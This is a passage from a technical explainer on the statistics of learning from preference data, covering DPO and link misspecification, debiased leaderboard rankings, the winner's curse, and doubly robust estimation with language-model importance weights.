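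The maximum score estimator, which Charles Manski introduced in 1975, loses this information because it counts only whether each $s_i$ is positive. It allows the amount of noise to vary from pair to pair, as it might between careful and careless judges, but it identifies only which response is better. Even with a simple linear index, its error shrinks like $n^{-1/3}$, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for Han's estimator.

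Kallus also proves a rate for RSPO. It matches OSPO's rate up to logarithmic factors for simple policy classes, but can be much slower for complex ones. In one of the paper's examples, OSPO's bound shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$ and RSPO's like $n^{-1/12}$, so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data for OSPO and 4,096 times as much for RSPO.

The count can't be optimised by gradient methods, because it changes in jumps. Kallus trains with a smooth substitute called pairs-of-pairs DPO:

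$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}\log\big(1+e^{-(s_i+s_j)}\big).$$

A batch of 16 comparisons yields 256 terms, and the code is hardly more complicated than DPO's. But the substitute reintroduces the logistic link. If the scores could take any values, both this loss and DPO's would be minimised when the scores equalled the log-odds of choice. In the four-response example without comparisons of A with D, the substitute would rank B above A, as DPO does. It can do better than DPO when the policy can't match all the log-odds, because it balances the errors differently, but the theorem for the exact count doesn't cover the substitute.

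### Learning from signs alone

The three SPO learners work on an existing dataset. *Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) also avoids the link, but it collects new comparisons throughout training. The algorithm adds a small random change to the policy's parameters, samples responses from the old and new policies, and asks a judge many times which policy's batch of responses is better. If most of the judgments favour the new policy, the algorithm steps in the direction of the change, and otherwise it steps the opposite way. The link doesn't matter for this decision as long as it is increasing and gives a 50% chance of preference for equal rewards.

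Zhang and Ying prove convergence to a stationary policy, one that no small change improves to first order. Their bound grows with the square root of the number of parameters, which is a serious drawback for a language model. It also gets worse when the link is nearly flat around zero. With Kallus's mixture link and an average reward difference of 0.5 between the batches, it takes about 13,500 votes for the majority to be right 98% of the time, whereas five are enough with the plain logistic link. An algorithm can work without knowing the link, but it still needs far more votes when judges' choices are close to random.

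### How the three learners performed

In Kallus's synthetic test, a prompt is a list of 20 random numbers and there are ten possible responses. The reference policy is uniform, and the reward is ten times the log ratio between a randomly generated network's policy and the reference. The trained policies use the same architecture as that network, so the policy class contains the best policy. Each method learned from 1,000 comparisons, and Kallus repeated the test 1,000 times. The shift in the link ranged from 0 (the plain logistic) to 1.5. Kallus recalibrated every method, including DPO, to a KL budget of 0.2, so differences in scale can't explain the results.

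All the methods did well with the logistic link. As the shift grew, DPO's reward fell. RSPO did somewhat better than DPO at small shifts, but its reward then fell too, as expected from its logistic loss. OSPO did best at every shift. PSPO's reward was lower than OSPO's but stayed roughly flat.

OSPO beats DPO even when the link is logistic, which is surprising because DPO's model is then correct and theory predicts that OSPO can at best tie. The link multiplies the reward by 4, and the reward is ten times a log ratio, so with a DPO temperature of 1 the policy would need log ratios 40 times those of the randomly generated network to fit the choices. OSPO can fit the choices with log ratios of any scale, so part of its advantage could come from easier training rather than from learning the link.

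In the second test, Kallus fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on 5,000 prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset. The reference model wrote two responses to each prompt, and the 1.7-billion-parameter reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 supplied the true reward. Kallus again simulated the choices from a mixture of two shifted logistic links. Over four runs, the methods performed about equally with a logistic link, and DPO fell behind as the shift grew. OSPO and PSPO gave noisier results than RSPO, which Kallus considers a good compromise between simplicity and robustness.

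This evidence is much weaker than the synthetic test, partly because there were only four runs. Kallus also rescaled the reward differences to a standard deviation of 1 and dropped the factor of 4 from the link, which makes the misspecification far milder. With a shift of 1.5, a developer who assumes a logistic link infers a difference of 0.30 when the true difference is 0.5, 0.62 when it is 1, and 1.36 when it is 2. These estimates are all 60% to 68% of the true values, and the KL budget corrects a nearly constant factor, so the wrong link alone should not make DPO do much worse at that shift. Training was also very short. The default was 100 batches of four comparisons, so each run trained on at most 400 of the 5,000. Kallus then measured reward on 64 prompts drawn from the same 5,000.

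The code also departs from the theorems, which describe policies that maximise each objective exactly. Training a neural network by gradient methods may not reach that maximum, and PSPO's objective has no useful gradient. For the Qwen test, Kallus smoothed PSPO's fitted link and mixed 5% of a logistic curve into the links of both PSPO and OSPO to keep training stable. In OSPO's theory, the data are split into four parts, for the link, the policy, the sign and the budget, but the code reuses the same data. The code also estimates the link partly from scores computed under earlier versions of the policy, and it averages over a fixed range of scores that doesn't narrow as the data grow.

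Both tests use simulated choices, so they don't measure how far real judges depart from a logistic link. A developer with human data could check this on held-out comparisons by plotting how often judges chose the first response against the score from a trained DPO policy. If the curve were logistic apart from its scale, there would be little reason to replace DPO's link. A clear departure would be harder to interpret, because a poorly trained policy or judges who vary in care could also cause it.

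## Are the guarantees firmer for comparing models than for training them?

The guarantees are firmer for comparing models, mainly because there is less to estimate. A leaderboard ranks a fixed set of finished models, so the target is a few numbers instead of a policy, and statisticians can put a confidence interval around each number. Each model writes its own responses, so the estimate needs no importance weights on text. Whoever runs the leaderboard can also choose the models for each prompt at random and record the probability of each pairing.

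### A corrected score for each model

In *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, Dennis Frauen and colleagues consider $K$ models. Let $g_{jk}(x)$ be the probability that a judge prefers model $j$'s response to model $k$'s for prompt $x$. The propensity $e_{jk}(x)$ is the probability that the platform collects a label for that pair on that prompt. A model's score is the average over prompts of some chosen function of the preference probabilities, $\theta = \mathbb{E}[F(g(x))]$. They study three such scores:

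- The Borda score is a model's average probability of beating the others.
- The Bradley-Terry score fits one number per model to the log-odds of choice by least squares, so it has a definition even when the Bradley-Terry model is wrong.
- Rank centrality imagines a user who keeps switching towards preferred models, and measures the share of time spent with each.

Let $o_{jk}$ be 1 if the platform collected the label and 0 otherwise, and let $z_{jk}$ be 1 if the judge chose model $j$. Write $J_{jk}$ for the derivative of $F$ with respect to $g_{jk}$. The efficient influence function is

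$$\varphi = F(g(x)) - \theta + \sum_{j\neq k}\frac{o_{jk}}{e_{jk}(x)}\,J_{jk}(g(x))\,\big\{z_{jk}-g_{jk}(x)\big\},$$

and the debiased estimator is

$$\hat\theta = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[F(\hat g(x_i)) + \sum_{j\neq k}\frac{o_{i,jk}}{\hat e_{jk}(x_i)}\,J_{jk}(\hat g(x_i))\,\big\{z_{i,jk}-\hat g_{jk}(x_i)\big\}\Big].$$

DRPO's estimator has a similar form but uses importance weights on responses instead of $o/e$. The derivative $J$ converts an error in a preference probability into an error in the score.

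Suppose half of all prompts are about code and half are casual chat. Judges prefer model A to model B on 70% of code prompts and 40% of chat prompts, so A's win rate is 55%. The platform collects labels on 30% of code prompts and 10% of chat prompts, which makes A's raw win rate 62.5%. A poor preference model predicts 60% everywhere. For a win rate, $J$ is 1, so the correction averages +10 points on code and −20 on chat. The overall correction is −5 points, which lowers the estimate from 60% to the correct 55%.

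When the propensities are known, this works for the Borda score however inaccurate the preference model is, because the score is linear in the preference probabilities. The other two scores are nonlinear in those probabilities, so their estimates keep an error proportional to the square of the preference model's error, as estimates of reward gaps do. These two scores therefore need an accurate preference model even when the platform controls the sampling.

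### How often the intervals contain the truth

Frauen and colleagues simulated wins, losses and ties among three models and fitted the preference probabilities with gradient-boosted trees. The table shows how often 95% intervals contained the true scores in 100 runs.

| Score | Estimator | 1,000 prompts | 2,000 prompts | 3,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | plug-in | 17% | 20% | 15% |
| Borda | debiased | 94% | 95% | 97% |
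| Bradley-Terry | plug-in | 9% | 7% | 5% |
| Bradley-Terry | debiased | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Rank centrality | plug-in | 12% | 6% | 5% |
| Rank centrality | debiased | 91% | 95% | 95% |

The plug-in intervals fail because they ignore errors in the preference model. Debiasing also cut the estimation error by roughly half or more. Coverage for the Bradley-Terry score averages 88%, too far below 95% to be chance over 300 runs. The leftover squared error is a likely cause, since log-odds curve steeply when one model nearly always wins.

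They also analysed 32,980 comparisons among 20 models from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. The plug-in and debiased rankings were similar, but the plug-in intervals had almost no width. Nobody knows the true ranking, so this test can't measure coverage. They had to estimate the propensities with a classifier, so the analysis lacks the protection of a known design.

Readers of a leaderboard look at many differences at once. Twenty models form 190 pairs, so if all the models were equally good, separate 95% intervals would show about nine or ten false differences. Simultaneous intervals prevent this by being wider, and a simple version for 190 pairs extends 3.65 standard errors each way instead of 1.96. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) calls the order of two models "statistically unresolved" if the simultaneous interval for their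 difference contains zero.

### Choosing which comparisons to collect

A platform that controls the sampling can also choose the propensities to reduce variance. Frauen and colleagues show that the total variance of the scores is lowest when the propensities are proportional to the square root of the ratio between each pair's contribution to the variance and its cost. In simulations, this cut the mean squared error by 4% to 15% compared with random collection, which is within the margin of error for 50 runs. Large gains are unlikely for win rates, because the standard deviation of a label is 0.5 for evenly matched models and still 0.3 when one wins 90% of the time, so the best design is close to uniform sampling.

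Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons*, save more by stopping early. Their test keeps a running total of evidence for each of two models, starting at 1. With a moderate setting and ordinary prompt sampling, a win multiplies a model's total by 1.5 and a loss halves it. If the model is the worse of the two, these multipliers average less than 1, and the chance that its total ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. Eight wins in a row from the start take a model's total past 20, which is enough to stop the test.

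A language model predicts which prompts will reveal a difference between the two models, and the test samples those prompts more often. The test corrects for this by multiplying the evidence by the ratio of the intended sampling probability to the actual one. Bad predictions can slow the test, but they can't raise the error rate above 5%.

Combined with a sorting algorithm, the test ranked 46 models using about 10% of the available comparisons. Its ranking agreed with 61.0% of judgements, compared with 62.6% for a Bradley-Terry ranking from all the data. The prompt predictions helped only modestly. With them, the test needed fewer labels than uniform sampling in 57% to 59% of trials. On a dataset with fewer than 100 labels per pair, the test picked the right model only 86% of the time. The 5% guarantee covers only comparisons that reach the threshold, and many in this dataset probably ran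 out of labels first.

### Models that never met

Frauen and colleagues' estimator requires every pair of models to have some chance of being compared on every kind of prompt, but a new model may have been compared with only a few others. Zhang, Belloni and colleagues (2025), in *Fisher Random Walk*, avoid this requirement by assuming that judges follow a Bradley-Terry model in which each model's score $\theta_i(x)$ can vary with the prompt. They estimate the average score difference between two models over the prompts on some topic.

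Suppose judges have compared A with B and B with C, but never A with C. Both true gaps are 1, so A is 2 ahead of C. A fitted model puts the gap between A and B at 0.5 and gets the other right, giving a plug-in estimate of 1.5. The correction follows the path from A to C and adds, for each pair on the way,

$$\frac{z_{ij}-\sigma(\hat\theta_i-\hat\theta_j)}{\sigma'(\hat\theta_i-\hat\theta_j)}.$$

Judges choose A over B 73% of the time, compared with the predicted 62%, and the slope of the logistic curve is 0.235. On average, the correction adds $0.109/0.235 \approx 0.46$, which brings the estimate to 1.96.

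Many paths usually connect two models, and Zhang and colleagues average over them with a random walk that starts at one model and stops when it reaches the other. At each step, the walk moves to a neighbour with probability proportional to the Fisher information in one comparison, $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that one model beats the other. If a model has faced only two opponents, one its equal and one it beats 99% of the time, the walk moves from that model to its equal 96% of the time. The walk therefore rarely follows lopsided comparisons, which provide little information about the size of the gap between two models.

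The weights can be computed without simulating the walk by treating each compared pair as a wire whose conductance is its Fisher information, and sending one unit of current from the first model to the second. The current through a wire equals the walk's average net number of crossings of it. Dividing that current by the Fisher information gives the voltage difference across the wire, which is the weight on that pair's prediction error, up to a constant. With 80 models, solving one system of equations for 80 voltages replaces a separate calculation for each of up to 3,160 pairs.

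The variance from judges' choices equals the electrical resistance between the two models in a network where each compared pair is a resistor. In the example, with 1,000 comparisons per pair and scores that don't vary between prompts, the standard error is 0.101. Adding a similar chain of comparisons through a model D would lower it to 0.071. Zhang and colleagues prove that the estimator reaches the semiparametric efficiency bound as the number of models grows.

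The simulations used 20, 50 and 80 models, with 500 to 2,000 comparisons for each connected pair, and fitted the scores with neural networks. Coverage over 100 rounds was close to 95% in every setting. These samples are large, totaling about 19,000 to over 400,000 comparisons. The Chatbot Arena data average only 174 comparisons per pair, well below the simulated minimum of 500. When the scores were nonlinear functions of a 50-dimensional prompt, the correction mainly reduced variance, with bias similar to the plug-in estimator's.

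The method depends on the Bradley-Terry model, which the simulated judges followed. If real judges chose A over C only 75% of the time, the true gap in log-odds would be 1.1, but the estimate would still converge to about 2. The error would go undetected because the data contain no comparisons of A with C. In Frauen and colleagues' simulations, an estimator that assumed Bradley-Terry was the most accurate when the assumption held, but was less accurate than the unrestricted estimator when it didn't.

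Zhang and colleagues also compared five language models on 500 medical and biology questions, with GPT-4 as the judge. GPT-4o ranked first on every topic. As the theory predicts, fewer differences were significant when they used only five of the ten model pairs, arranged in a ring. Each pair answered each question 100 times, and the analysis treats these repeats as independent prompts, which understates the uncertainty if the aim is to rank models on a whole topic. If the gap between two models varies across questions with a standard deviation of 1, the standard error from 100 questions is 0.1, but counting 10,000 answers as separate questions gives 0.01.

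### What training adds

Training searches over policies and keeps the one with the best estimate. Suppose several policies all have a true total preference of 50%, and each has an independent, unbiased estimate with a standard error of 2 points.

| Policies compared | Average estimate for the apparent best | Chance that its 95% interval lies wholly above 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 53.1% | 22% |
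| 100 | 55.0% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 56.5% | almost 100% |

An estimator that is unbiased for each fixed policy is still biased upwards for the policy with the highest estimate. This is called the winner's curse, or the optimizer's curse, and it affects doubly robust objectives too, as *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025) points out.

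The search can also pick the wrong policy. If one policy is 3 points better than every rival, the estimates identify it 86% of the time when there is one rival, but only 18% of the time when there are 100. Unequal noise makes this worse, because the search favours policies with noisier estimates. If twenty policies are equally good, and the standard error is 1 point for ten of them and 5 points for the other ten, the apparent best comes from the noisier group about 99% of the time. In off-policy estimation, the noisier estimates tend to be for the policies furthest from the behaviour policy, since those have the largest weights.

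A guarantee for training must therefore bound the largest error over the whole policy class, as DRPO's does through the term $\sqrt{v/n}$. Real estimates are correlated because they share data, so the effective number of policies is smaller than the number of possible settings of the weights. It can still be large, because a language model can adapt its response to every prompt. Suppose a reward model scores two equally good responses to each prompt with independent errors of standard deviation 0.5. A policy that always picks the higher-scoring one has an estimated reward 0.28 too high. Adding prompts doesn't average this error away, because the policy also picks the higher-scoring response to each new prompt. With 100 responses per prompt, the estimate is 1.25 too high.

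Computing the doubly robust estimate on held-out comparisons removes the selection bias from the final score, but it can't recover a better policy that the search missed. Training a second reward model on held-out data as the evaluator is not enough. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, simulated the assignment of refugees to cities so that no policy could beat random assignment. Evaluation with fitted models still produced estimated employment gains of around 60%. They show that false gains can occur even with accurate models, randomised data and separate samples for learning and evaluation, because regularisation can bias both models in the same direction. Two reward models trained on different comparisons could likewise both overrate long answers.

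A developer who can afford new labels can check the trained policy more directly by sampling its responses and having people compare them with the reference policy's. The trained policy is fixed by then, and its responses need no importance weights, so an ordinary confidence interval for the win rate is valid.

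## Do the accuracy conditions hold when the first-stage models are language models?

A developer who collects new labels for a finished policy needs no first-stage models. Reusing old comparisons requires a preference model and usually a model of the behaviour policy. For valid confidence intervals and full efficiency, the product of the two models' errors must shrink faster than $1/\sqrt n$. That condition describes what happens as data accumulate, but a developer has only one dataset and needs the product to be small at that sample size.

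### What the product condition demands at 10,000 pairs

In the earlier example with two responses, the estimate of total preference from 10,000 pairs has a standard error of about half a percentage point. The bias can't exceed the product of the two root mean squared errors, measured on the target policy's responses. The table assumes a preference model whose probabilities are typically off by 10 percentage points.

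| Relative error in a response's behaviour probability | Largest bias | How often a 95% interval contains the truth at that bias |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2 points | 93% |
| 5% | 0.5 points | 83% |
| 10% | 1 point | 48% |
| 30% | 3 points | almost never |

If the two models' errors average zero, the bias reaches these limits only when the errors are perfectly correlated. With a correlation of 0.2, a 30% error in the behaviour probabilities causes a bias of 0.6 points instead of 3. But a developer rarely knows the correlation, and two models built on the same language model may well make errors on the same responses.

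### How accurate preference models are

Developers usually report a preference model's accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which it favours the response the judge chose. For the HH dialogues, Xu and colleagues trained versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model for one, two and three passes over the data. They kept the one-pass version to avoid overconfidence, and its accuracy was 72.1%. Frankel and colleagues tested trained reward models, and Pham and colleagues tested a vision-language model. These models agreed with people on 66% to 93% of pairs.

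The theory's conditions concern the typical gap between predicted and true choice probabilities, $\|\hat g-g\|$, which neither accuracy nor calibration measures. Consider a model that always gives the response it favours a 72% chance of being chosen. If people choose that response 72% of the time in every pair, the predictions are exactly right. If people choose it 95% of the time in half the pairs and 49% of the time in the other half, the predictions are still about 72% accurate and still calibrated, meaning that responses given a 72% chance win 72% of the time, but each prediction is off by 23 percentage points.

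Overconfidence doesn't affect a reward model's ranking accuracy. A model that ranks responses correctly but doubles every reward difference predicts an 88% chance that one response is preferred over another when the true chance is 73%. Dividing all its rewards by a constant fitted on held-out labels removes this error, but not errors that vary with topic or length.

One label per pair can't separate the model's error from the randomness in people's choices. If two people label each pair independently, however, their randomness averages out of the product of the two residuals:

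$$\mathbb{E}\big[(z_1-\hat g)(z_2-\hat g)\big] = \|\hat g-g\|^2.$$

With 10,000 pairs labelled twice, this average has a standard error of about 0.0025, small enough to detect a typical error of 10 percentage points (0.01 when squared). A developer could also train on 2,500 pairs and then on 10,000. If the error shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$, the larger sample should cut it by 29%. Developers can't tell from accuracy on single labels whether a reward model meets the condition.

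A first-stage model that is accurate on the recorded pairs may still be inaccurate on the target policy's responses. If importance weights can be as large as 4, a typical error of 10 points on the recorded responses could be 20 points on the target policy's. If the weights can be as large as 100, the upper bound on the typical error is 100 points, which is too large to be informative.

### Why the behaviour policy is harder to estimate

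The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so errors multiply. If a model's estimate of every token probability is 2% too low, its estimate for a 200-token response is $0.98^{200} \approx 1/57$ of the true probability. An importance weight that divides by this estimate is then about 57 times too large.

On new responses from the behaviour policy, a fitted model's log-probabilities are on average lower than the true ones, and the average gap is its excess prediction loss. A model that underestimates token probabilities by an average of 2% has a perplexity (a standard measure of how well a model predicts text) about 2% above the best possible, which would be excellent by ordinary standards.

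This error grows with response length, so dividing all the weights by their average does not remove it, as it would an error that is the same for every response. The weight is 7.5 times too large for a 100-token response and about 430 times too large for a 300-token one, so after the division the longer response still counts 57 times too much relative to the shorter one. Reward models are also prone to length-related errors, so the two models' errors may be strongly correlated.

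Clipping limits the damage from large weights but can also remove the correction. DRPO's estimator multiplies each residual by the difference between the two responses' weights. If both weights hit the cap, that difference is zero, and the pair contributes only the preference model's predictions.

To keep the relative error for a 200-token response at 2%, token-level errors must average no more than 0.01% if they all have the same sign, or about 0.14% if they are independent. Sampling error alone makes this very hard. In large samples, a correctly specified model with $d$ free parameters fitted to $N$ responses has a relative error of roughly $\sqrt{d/N}$. Ten thousand pairs contain 20,000 responses, so a 2% error allows about eight parameters, while fine-tuning usually adjusts millions. Pre-training helps if the starting model is already very close to the distribution that produced the responses,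 which is unlikely when a public dataset mixes text from many models and people.

### Learning the weights directly

A developer can avoid estimating the probability of a response by learning the importance weight itself. This is called Riesz regression, after the theorem that guarantees that a suitable weight function exists. For the value of a policy, it looks for the function $\alpha(x,y)$ that minimises

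$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\mu}\big[\alpha(x,y)^2\big] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[\alpha(x,y)\big].$$

Up to a constant, this loss equals the mean squared difference between $\alpha$ and $\pi/\mu$ on the recorded responses. Computing it takes only recorded responses and samples from the target policy. In the example, the loss is $0.8a^2 + 0.2b^2 - 2(0.2a + 0.8b)$, which is smallest at the correct weights, 0.25 for A and 4 for B.

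Newey and colleagues fit the weight function with a neural network, restricting it to the same set of functions as the regression it corrects. That restriction could make the problem much easier for text. If the reward model is linear in 4,096 features, the weights only have to make each feature's weighted average over the recorded responses match its average over the target policy's responses, even if they are wrong for individual texts. But the correction then removes only errors that are linear in those features. If people care about factual errors that the features don't capture, the resulting bias remains.

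A flexible network can make the loss arbitrarily low. Two long responses are almost never identical, so the network can learn to give every recorded response a weight of 0 and every sampled one a huge weight $M$, which makes the loss $-2M$. Hines and Hines (2025), in *Automatic debiasing of neural networks via moment-constrained learning*, point out that researchers usually respond by stopping training early, which can make the result sensitive to the stopping time and learning rate.

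Their alternative starts from a known function whose average over the target policy's responses isn't zero. For a policy's value, this can be the constant 1. Among functions that average zero over the target policy's responses, the network then learns the one closest to 1 on the recorded responses. In the example, that function is 0.92 for A and −0.23 for B. Subtracting these values from 1 gives 0.08 and 1.23, which are in the same ratio as the correct weights, 1 to 16. A separate step uses the data for the final estimate to set the weights' scale, which helps control extreme weights. The method estimated treatment and derivative effects better than existing methods in partly simulated data, but Hines and Hines didn't test it on text.

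### Cross-fitting and shared pre-training

A developer can reduce the computation needed for cross-fitting by freezing the language model and refitting only a small scoring layer for each fold. This is valid if the frozen part was not trained on the comparisons.

Xu and colleagues' theorems require first-stage models that are independent of the comparisons, but their HH experiments don't seem to have met this condition. They estimated the behaviour policy by training a model for three passes on both responses in each HH preference pair, and trained the preference models on the same dataset. A model trained repeatedly on a response tends to overestimate that response's probability, which makes the response's importance weight too small. A preference model that has memorised labels has residuals that are too small, and both errors weaken the correction.

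Shared pre-training doesn't by itself violate the independence that cross-fitting needs. The pretrained model is the same in every fold, and if its training data did not include the comparisons, it is a fixed starting point. This holds even if that data included similar text, or if both first-stage models start from the same pretrained model.

Cross-fitting doesn't help when the pre-training data include the comparisons themselves, as they may for a public dataset that has been online for years, because every fold then starts from a model already trained on the held-out labels. If the preference model has memorised a random 10% of the labels, the correction is 10% too small. Comparing the model's residuals on the old pairs with those on newly collected pairs of the same kind would reveal substantial memorisation.

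### Finite complexity and the size of a transformer

Cross-fitting removes the complexity limit on the first-stage models, but not on the policies that training searches over. DRPO's theorem assumes that the policy class has a finite Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) index, which is the $v$ in its bound. The related VC dimension is the largest number of examples that a class of functions can split into two groups in every possible way.

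A transformer with a fixed number of finite-precision weights can represent only finitely many policies, so the assumption technically holds. However, for neural networks $v$ is generally at least comparable to the number of parameters, and the TL;DR policy had about a billion parameters. With 10,000 comparisons, the bound's $\sqrt{v/n}$ term is about 316, while total preference can't exceed 1. Reducing that term to 0.1 would take about 100 billion comparisons.

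The DRPO theorem's error bound depends on the complexity of the whole policy class, and such bounds are usually far too pessimistic for neural networks. Fine-tuning starts from a trained model and takes small steps, so it reaches only a tiny part of what the architecture can represent. A bound based on how far the policy moves might be informative. For a real language model, the theorem shows how the sources of error combine but doesn't give a useful limit on their total.

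### Could a better estimator relax the condition?

Balakrishnan and colleagues (2023) proposed a framework for studying how well any estimator can do when we assume only that the first-stage models' errors are below certain limits. They call it structure-agnostic because it assumes nothing about smoothness or sparsity. Jin and Syrgkanis (2024) prove in *Structure-agnostic Optimality of Doubly Robust Learning for Treatment Effect Estimation* that doubly robust estimators of an average treatment effect are optimal in this sense, up to constant factors. If the squared errors of the two first-stage models are $e$ and $f$, no estimator can guarantee a squared error smaller than the order of $ef + 1/n$.

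The proof constructs two sets of possible worlds. All agree with the fitted models to within the stated errors, and data from the two sets are almost indistinguishable, but the true effects differ by about the product of the errors. Any estimator must therefore be wrong in some of these worlds. If both first-stage errors are 0.1, the unavoidable error is on the order of 0.01. *Doubly-robust inference and optimality in structure-agnostic models with smoothness* (2024) also concludes, from a similar bound, that an error of order $1/\sqrt n$ requires additional conditions.

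The 2024 theorem covers two treatments, each with an estimated probability bounded away from zero, whereas a language model chooses among a vast number of possible texts. *Sharp Structure-Agnostic Lower Bounds for General Linear Functional Estimation* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2025) extends the theory to a broad class of averages of an unknown function, including cases where the training and target distributions differ. This result is closer to preference learning because total preference for a fixed policy is also an average of an unknown function.

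These results treat the fitted models as given, and a developer who can retrain them may be able to do better. Gu (2025), in *Open Problem*, argued that it was still unsettled whether the standard method is optimal with black-box learners. Much of the later work uses the partially linear model, in which an outcome is a constant times a treatment, plus an unknown function of other variables, plus noise. Jin, Mackey and Syrgkanis (2025), in *It's Hard to Be Normal*, show that the standard method is optimal when the noise in the treatment is Gaussian, but not when it is independent and non-Gaussian. They also prove that, for a binary treatment, the product rate can't be improved even if the distribution of the other variables is known. By analogy, collecting more unlabelled prompts probably wouldn't relax the condition.

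In 2026, Gu's work split each first-stage error into two parts. The approximation error is what remains with the best function in the class, and the stochastic error comes from having limited data. *Sharp Structure-Agnostic Minimax Risk for Partial Linear Models* (2026) notes that earlier bounds used only the total. Gu (2026), in *Optimal use of a black-box learner in semiparametric estimation*, gives an estimator whose error is of order

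$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n} + \delta_{a,\mu}\,\delta_{a,\pi} + \delta_s^2,$$

where $\delta_{a,\mu}$ and $\delta_{a,\pi}$ are the approximation errors for the outcome and treatment functions and $\delta_s$ is the stochastic error. Gu also proves that no estimator can improve on this rate in general. The method adjusts the correction weights so that they approximately satisfy balance conditions, which an adversary chooses to expose the worst imbalance.

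Suppose the approximation errors are 0.02 for the outcome model and 0.3 for the treatment model, and the stochastic error is 0.1. The standard product is $(0.02 + 0.1)(0.3 + 0.1) = 0.048$, while the last two terms of Gu's rate add up to 0.016. The gain is largest when one model is much worse than the other, and an estimated behaviour policy is probably much worse than the outcome model. But the stochastic error still has to be small. For a class with VC dimension $D$, it is at most about $\sqrt{D\log(en/D)/n}$. With 10,000 records, this bound is 0.09 for $D = 10$ and 0.24 for $D = 100$.

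*Optimally taming biases in black-box models for efficient semiparametric estimation* (Gu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) studies the case where the treatment function can't be estimated consistently. The error of its proposed estimator depends on the outcome model's approximation error plus the square of that model's stochastic error, so the estimator benefits from a larger network than is best for prediction. In one example with 10,000 records, ignoring constants, the best network for prediction has a width times depth of about 4.6, and both errors are 0.046. Raising that product to 10 gives an approximation error of 0.01 and a stochastic error of 0.1. The larger network predicts slightly worse, but it contributes only 0.02 to the proposed estimator's error, compared with about 0.09 for the standard method with the smaller network. These results are for fully connected networks and a single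 coefficient, not for transformers that generate text.

None of this lets a developer confirm that the product condition holds. Liu, Mukherjee and Robins (2026), in *On the Asymptotic Inadmissibility of Double Machine Learning Estimators Under Structure-Agnostic Models*, describe tests that can reject the condition for targets whose bias is a product of two errors. They explain that no test can reliably detect every violation without further assumptions, however large the sample. The tests can therefore provide evidence against a confidence interval but not for it.

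### When the developer sampled the responses

A developer who generated the responses can record their exact probabilities, which makes the product of errors zero. The estimate for any fixed policy is then unbiased if the behaviour policy gives positive probability to every response the fixed policy can produce and the weights are not clipped. Recording the probabilities is the best solution to the difficulties above, and it takes very little extra work if the developer plans for it.

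The recorded probabilities must describe how the responses entered the dataset, including the sampling temperature, the system prompt and any later filtering. If the developer discards half the responses for being too long, each remaining response was twice as likely to appear in the dataset as the model's own probability indicates. Small software differences can also compound across tokens. If the program that computes the probabilities differs from the one that generated the text by 0.1% per token, always in the same direction, the weight for a 200-token response is off by about 22%.

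When responses come from several models, the behaviour probability is the average of the models' probabilities, weighted by how often each model was used. Computing it requires scoring every response under every model, which is often impossible for closed models and always impossible for human writers. Most large public datasets include responses from one or the other, so their users still have to estimate the behaviour policy or learn the importance weights.

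Knowing the probabilities also doesn't reduce the $\sqrt{v/n}$ term that comes from searching over policies. Exact weights can still be enormous, because small differences between the target and behaviour policies multiply over hundreds of tokens, as estimation errors do.

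## What happens when the preference data come from another policy?

Even when a developer knows the behaviour policy exactly, the data may not cover some of the target policy's responses. The importance weights on the rest may also be so uneven that a large dataset holds little usable information.

### Responses the data never contain

Suppose that, in the earlier example with responses A and B, the target policy also produces a third response, C, 30% of the time, but the behaviour policy never does. The dataset then has no judgments of C, so the correction can't adjust the preference model's prediction for it. If that prediction is 20 percentage points too high, the estimate of total preference will be 6 points too high, however many pairs the developer collects from the behaviour policy.

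Coverage rules this out by requiring that the ratio $\pi/\mu$ never exceed some constant. Language models give some probability to every text, but gaps like C can still occur because developers often generate data with top-p sampling, which drops the least likely tokens at each step. In *SIMPLEMIX*, for example, Li and Khashabi (2025) sample only from the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability. If a target policy can sample any token and picks a dropped one 1% of the time, about 87% of its 200-token responses could never have appeared in the data.

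Very small probabilities cause nearly the same problem. If the behaviour policy produces a response once in a million attempts, a dataset of 20,000 responses to that prompt has only about a 2% chance of including it. The estimate is right on average because the response gets a very large weight when it does appear, but in the other 98% of datasets the correction misses it.

DPO also needs coverage, although it uses no importance weights. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three responses, of which the reference policy produces only two. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of those two responses' probabilities. If the best policy gives them 50% each, a policy that gives them 30% each and the unseen response 40% has the same loss. Song and colleagues also show that DPO can fail even if it learns the reward of each covered response, not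 just the difference between their rewards, to within a small error. With $\beta = 0.1$, underestimating both rewards by 0.05 moves 39% of the probability to the unseen response.

PPO samples from the current policy during training, so its KL penalty applies to the unseen response as soon as the policy starts producing it. Song and colleagues prove that this kind of training needs only local coverage, which limits the ratio for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference. The proof assumes that the reward model's outputs are bounded.

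### How the weights grow with length

The weight on a response is the product of the ratios for its tokens. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *VESPO*, point out that the variance of this product grows exponentially with length. The noise in a weighted average depends on the second moment of the weights, $\mathbb{E}_\mu[w^2]$, which equals one plus the chi-square divergence between the two policies. This divergence is the average squared relative difference between their probabilities. If each token adds the same divergence $c$, whatever came before it, then over $T$ tokens

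$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[w^2] = (1+c)^T.$$

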